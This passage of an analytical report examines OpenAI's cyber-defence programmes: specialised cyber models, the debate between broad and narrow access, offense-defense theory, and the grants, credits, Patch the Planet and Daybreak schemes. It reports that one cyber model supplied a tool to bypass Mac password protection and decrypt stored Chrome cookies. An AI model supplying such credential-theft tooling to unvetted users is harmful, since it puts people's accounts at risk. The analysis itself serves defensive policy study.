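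One of OpenAI's published examples shows how much now depends on vetting. A user asks for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies, which can give whoever holds them access to someone's accounts. Of the four versions OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the tool. A professional tester might need it to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief could use it to break into accounts. In February, OpenAI had cited credential theft as an example of a clearly malicious request.

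Despite its specialisation, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them well, perhaps because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Blue may be the better choice for a defender who has to explain a flaw to a busy software maintainer.

### Broad or narrow access

In April 2026, OpenAI was arguing for broad access to advanced cyber capabilities, while Anthropic was limiting them to a small number of partners through Project Glasswing (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026).

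OpenAI argues in the action plan that criminals already use AI to write deceptive messages, look for targets and develop malware, and that they don't need the best models for much of this. Other developers, including those who release their models openly, will probably catch up soon, so restricting a powerful model to a few partners would leave most defenders without it during the short period when it could give them an advantage. A large bank can pay for good security whether or not it is a partner, but a water utility or school district often cannot.

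The case for narrow access is also strong. A few organisations maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on, so giving them a model first can protect millions of people who never use the model themselves. A developer can check a few dozen partners far more thoroughly than thousands of users. Each additional user might misuse the model or have their account stolen, and nobody can take back an exploit once it has spread. If a model can break into hardened systems, even a small error rate in vetting may be too high. For example, if 1 in 1,000 approved users were malicious, a group of 50 would probably contain none, while a group of 10,000 would contain about ten.

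OpenAI's plan to reach small organisations through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for many clients, has a similar weakness. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* argues that this shifts more of the oversight risk onto the intermediaries. Attackers already abuse the remote-management tools these companies use. This abuse accounted for 26% of the threats detected on clients' devices in a 2026 report by the security firm Guardz, which TechInformed cites.

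The companies' positions are closer than the April dispute suggests. When OpenAI had a Critical model of its own, it first gave Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue. Both companies also signed an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They still differ on how quickly a model should move from a small group to wider access. A cautious first stage seems right for a Critical model, since OpenAI can widen access later much more easily than it can undo a leak.

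Access to Daybreak has grown well beyond a few partners. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including law enforcement bodies. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in a month.

### Whether AI favours defence

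Broad access makes most sense if defenders gain more from these models than attackers do. In April OpenAI was "confident" that advanced AI could shift the balance towards defence through faster patching and better detection. It was more guarded by October, when *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the defenders' advantage as "potentially temporary".

Theory supports the more guarded view. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models attackers and defenders who both invest more in finding software vulnerabilities. In the model, the added investment tends to help attackers at first and defenders later, once both sides are finding most of the vulnerabilities.

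Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them, and defenders immediately patch every flaw they find. Attackers are then left with 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws. If both sides find 10%, that is 9 flaws. At 50% it rises to 25, and at 90% it falls back to 9. But if defenders have a head start and find 90% while attackers find 50%, only 5 usable flaws remain, which is the best argument for giving defenders the stronger models first.

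But defenders do not patch everything immediately. In the same example, if both sides find 90% of the flaws and an organisation installs none of the patches, attackers have 90 ways in. A patch can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was. The Boston group's agents could already reproduce many known vulnerabilities cheaply in 2025, and Astra's results on ExploitBench suggest that newer models are much better at turning known flaws into exploits, so organisations that install patches late will have less time before an attack.

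Finding flaws faster also creates more work for the people who fix them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 vulnerabilities in one operating system's kernel, each of which could give an intruder greater control. Somebody has to check each report, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and get it onto users' machines. Google fixed a serious flaw that the same model found in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and browsers can usually update themselves. But a hospital can't get such a fix for an old machine if the maker no longer issues patches.

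OpenAI's confidence is therefore better justified for software with active maintainers and automatic updates than for the ageing systems many small organisations run. Those organisations may benefit more from help installing patches and replacing old equipment than from access to a stronger model.

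## How the program moved from research grants to large-scale credits

While its first research grants were running, OpenAI began giving cybersecurity defenders free access to ChatGPT. By June 2024 many people in the field had free ChatGPT Plus accounts, a paid version of the chatbot. OpenAI then extended the offer to Team and Enterprise accounts, which serve whole organisations, starting with the Research and Education Network for Uganda. It said defenders often used ChatGPT to put log entries into plainer language, write code to examine evidence, and summarise incidents under time pressure. OpenAI published no eligibility rules for the accounts and did not say what recipients had to do in return.

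In March 2025 OpenAI invited research proposals on five new priorities. Three concerned defending ordinary computer systems: finding and patching vulnerabilities, detecting skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time, and making AI work more reliably with existing security tools. The other two were keeping models from revealing private training data and protecting AI agents from attack. The 2023 list had included little about protecting AI systems, but OpenAI had since funded such work at Dartmouth and Berkeley, so the new list partly reflected research the company was already supporting.

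OpenAI also introduced microgrants, small awards of API credits for researchers who wanted to test an idea quickly. Applicants needed a "high quality" proposal. OpenAI did not say how much a microgrant was worth.

The larger change came in February 2026, when OpenAI announced that the program would "focus on large-scale deployment of our models". It committed $10 million in API credits and looked for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software or critical infrastructure. Such a record is good evidence that a team can get its patches accepted, and it makes misuse less likely. But a doctoral student with a promising method and no record would have had a better chance under the 2023 terms.

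OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients in April, all of them security companies. Socket and Semgrep look for dangers in the components programmers use to build software, while Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with expert vulnerability researchers. By contrast, most recipients named in 2024 were university groups. OpenAI did not say how much each company received. Its post also lists large firms such as JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia as participants in Trusted Access for Cyber, but does not mention grants to them.

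### What Socket uses the credits for

Most programs contain packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. An attacker who slips malicious code into a popular package can reach every program that installs it.

Socket checks every new package and version on the major registries almost as soon as it appears. Its system uses OpenAI's models to help analyze the code, behavior and metadata, and how the author published the package. The system flags anything that looks like an attack so that Socket can protect its users.

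The cost of this work rises with the number of packages. If a company checked 10,000 new versions a day at 10 cents each, it would pay $365,000 a year for the models alone, an expense that credits are well suited to cover.

Gooding reports that the system identified a malicious package within six minutes of its publication. Attackers had used the package to compromise Axios, a JavaScript component for sending web requests. Quick detection matters because other projects may install a new version within minutes. But Gooding was writing on the day OpenAI named the recipients, and Socket had begun this work before the credits existed, so the Axios case shows what the system can do but not how much the grant improved it. Gooding also gives no figures for false alarms or missed attacks.

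Semgrep's use of AI is also tied to a commercial product. Semgrep (2026) combines a language model with fixed rules, and reports that this finds up to eight times as many real flaws as a model alone, with half the false alarms. If independent tests confirm this, it supports using models alongside older tools rather than in place of them.

### Whether the research grants are still open

The research grants still appear to be open to applications. OpenAI's undated application form lets a team request either a full research grant or only API credits, and asks for a budget, milestones and a plan for sharing results. *Open AI*, a notice from the research office at Israel's Technion university, gives 31 December 2026 as the closing date, but OpenAI describes applications as rolling.

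The application form is still open, but that doesn't show that OpenAI is still awarding research grants. The only recipients it has named since the February change received credits. A university team could reasonably apply, but it should not count on cash for salaries.

### Patch the Planet

In June 2026 OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, which helps the people who maintain open-source software find and fix flaws. Many maintainers have little spare time. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

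Maintainers of important projects can apply for a week of work from a Trail of Bits engineer. They also receive six months of ChatGPT Pro, API credits, and conditional access to Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding and patching vulnerabilities. The engineer first asks what the project needs, then uses AI to look for flaws, checks the results, removes duplicates, and writes patches. Maintainers decide which patches to accept.

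The human checks are essential because the models raise many false alarms. Without guidance, they also tend to rate every flaw as critical. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that giving the model a cryptography project's own security documentation greatly reduced false alarms, because the documentation described what the software was supposed to protect against.

AI saved the most time in setting up tests. GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to build a system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Trail of Bits estimated that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks.

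Published counts of the first week's results differ. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of security issues and dozens of merged patches, which are patches that projects had accepted into their code. The public list from Trail of Bits (2026) has 51 issues, 19 of them fixed, and 64 proposed code changes, 37 of them merged. Both counts can be right, because many projects accept security reports only in private and the list omits most of those reports. Some of the 64 changes added tests or features instead of fixing a vulnerability.

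A later, undated count by Trail of Bits shows how the work has grown:

| Stage | Number | Share of reported issues |
|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, across 72 codebases | 2,055 | 100% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |

Another Trail of Bits page, which gives slightly lower figures, states that its total includes reports closed during triage. Those reports are probably counted as unpatched, so the real backlog should be smaller than 1,376. The count is also a poor measure of how much harm the work prevented. Much of the published list concerns Scapy, a program for examining network traffic, and many of the flaws only make it stop recording.

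PHP, a programming language used to run websites, was a more important case. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026 reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in it. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes two critical flaws affecting 70% of websites. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while OpenAI and several security companies spent two months helping prepare protections before the details became public. Wiz, another security company, had found both flaws independently, so PHP might have fixed them without Patch the Planet. But the second discovery also suggests that an attacker could have found them.

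OpenAI calls Patch the Planet a Daybreak initiative and does not place it under the grant program. But Trail of Bits and Calif, which work on Patch the Planet, also received credits from the $10 million. OpenAI has not said whether those credits paid for any of the results above.

### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a scheme for organisations with few security resources, such as water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. They can receive subsidised access to Daybreak, training and technical support. OpenAI began the scheme in the United States and wants recipients to use the whole amount within six months.

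OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form, which is separate from the grant program's, asks what an organisation protects and how credits would help it find and fix vulnerabilities. In the announcement, OpenAI does not require the proven record it wanted in February. This is sensible, because a small water utility is unlikely to have one. OpenAI presents the scheme as part of Daybreak and does not mention the grant program.

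The scheme includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), through which thousands of American public bodies share warnings and get help during attacks. Participating public bodies and water systems will receive training, hands-on help and access to the models. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, says participants will vary in size, region and experience, and promises to produce guidance and lessons for others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* says OpenAI has not disclosed how many organisations are in the first group.

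The pilot comes at a difficult time for MS-ISAC because, according to StateScoop, the US government's cybersecurity agency ended its cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security in 2025. A six-month subsidy from a company is a poor substitute for steady public funding, though it may help some members.

The only results OpenAI reported at the launch came from an earlier, smaller offer. After attacks on American water systems, it had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, Daybreak access and technical help. Teams checked code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that they worked while the water systems kept running. OpenAI did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

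Later in September, OpenAI agreed to help Ukraine protect its power, water and other essential systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*, reports a pledge of over $1 billion in subsidised tokens for this work. This may be the same billion, since OpenAI had said it would extend the scheme to partner countries within weeks, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

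### Why the three amounts are not comparable

OpenAI's headline figures rose from $1 million in 2023 to $10 million in February 2026 and $1 billion in September. These amounts cover different kinds of support, so they aren't directly comparable.

Cash costs the giver its full value, and a recipient can spend it on whatever the project needs, including staff. Some of the original $1 million may have been cash, although the terms also allowed credits. The $10 million consists entirely of credits, valued at OpenAI's prices. If $100 worth of model use cost OpenAI $40 to provide, the full $10 million would cost it $4 million, and unused credits would cost it almost nothing. Credits are worth their face value only to a company that would have bought the same model use anyway.

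The $1 billion is even harder to value. OpenAI describes it in one passage as subsidised access, and in others as a package that also includes training, technical support and partnerships. Help Net Security calls it credit against OpenAI's own products, while Axios lists the whole package in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, writes that OpenAI pledged to "spend" the money, which could suggest a cash budget. Subsidised access may also not be free. If a utility gets $100 of model use at a 75% discount, OpenAI could count either $75 or $100 towards its total, and it has not explained which it counts.

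The six-month target is also very ambitious, because it requires organisations to use about $5.5 million worth of support a day. If 2,000 organisations, the number OpenAI had already approved for Daybreak, shared the total equally, each would receive $500,000. A water utility with one overworked computer technician could hardly use that much model access in six months. Another technician would be more useful, but credits cannot pay for one.

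### Research grants compared with credits

Research grants have so far produced more open results than credits. The Berkeley, Dartmouth and Boston groups published methods that others could check, and some of their findings reflected badly on existing defences and on OpenAI's own models. A company that receives credits has less reason to publish its failures, and much of what it learns may go into a product. OpenAI says it wants participants to "share what they discover", and it still asks for maximal public benefit on the grant form. Patch the Planet meets this standard better than the company grants do, because its patches become part of software that anyone can use. Its engineers have to keep some flaws secret until a fix is ready, to protect users.

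Credits usually bring practical benefits faster than research grants. After Trail of Bits privately reported eight problems in aiohttp, a Python component for web communication, its maintainers fixed all of them within hours. Research can take years. OpenAI described the Dartmouth project in 2024, and the paper appeared in 2026. OpenAI argues that speed is now crucial because attackers will soon have similar models. That is a good reason to fund immediate repairs, which credits can support by helping teams fix many flaws of a known type. Research is no less necessary, because a better defence against prompt injection could also protect future systems.

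Reliance on one supplier is a greater problem with credits than with grants. A utility that organises its security around Daybreak may face a bill it can't afford when the subsidy ends, and OpenAI's announcement contains no plan for this. OpenAI has made switching easier by publishing the design of its own automated system for finding and fixing flaws, so that others could adapt it, and by letting Codex Security export its findings in formats that other tools can read. These steps are more useful to organisations that have engineers.

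OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the shift. As with the earlier grants, recipients may become paying customers, and security companies that build on its models bring in their own customers. OpenAI says that strong defensive tools should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few", and that it is starting with defenders who have the fewest resources. Both motives can be real, and the public can benefit from a subsidy that also works as marketing. But a funder with no models to sell might have spent part of the money on staff, new equipment or a competitor's tools.

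The most serious weakness of credits is that they mainly pay for finding vulnerabilities, which is no longer the scarce work. OpenAI says the bottleneck has moved to patching, and Trail of Bits agrees. More reports can even lead to fewer fixes. Suppose a maintainer has 20 hours a week, needs half an hour to check a report and two hours to fix a real flaw, and half of all reports are real. With 10 reports a week, the maintainer can check them all and fix the five real flaws in 15 hours. With 40 reports, checking them all takes the full 20 hours and leaves no time for fixes.

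OpenAI is responding by automating more of the repair work and funding experts who check reports and write patches. By June 2026, people had marked more than 70,000 Codex Security findings as fixed, and automatic checks had classified over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI did not give the total number of findings, so these figures don't show whether repairs are keeping up with new findings.

Patch the Planet deals with the bottleneck more directly by giving maintainers an engineer's time. If the maintainer in the example received 20 confirmed flaws with good patches and needed an hour to review each, all 20 could be fixed in a week. But projects had merged patches for only 23% of the issues in Trail of Bits' count, and users are not protected until they install the new version. Axios adds that many critical infrastructure organisations need more workers who understand the physical systems they are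 defending.
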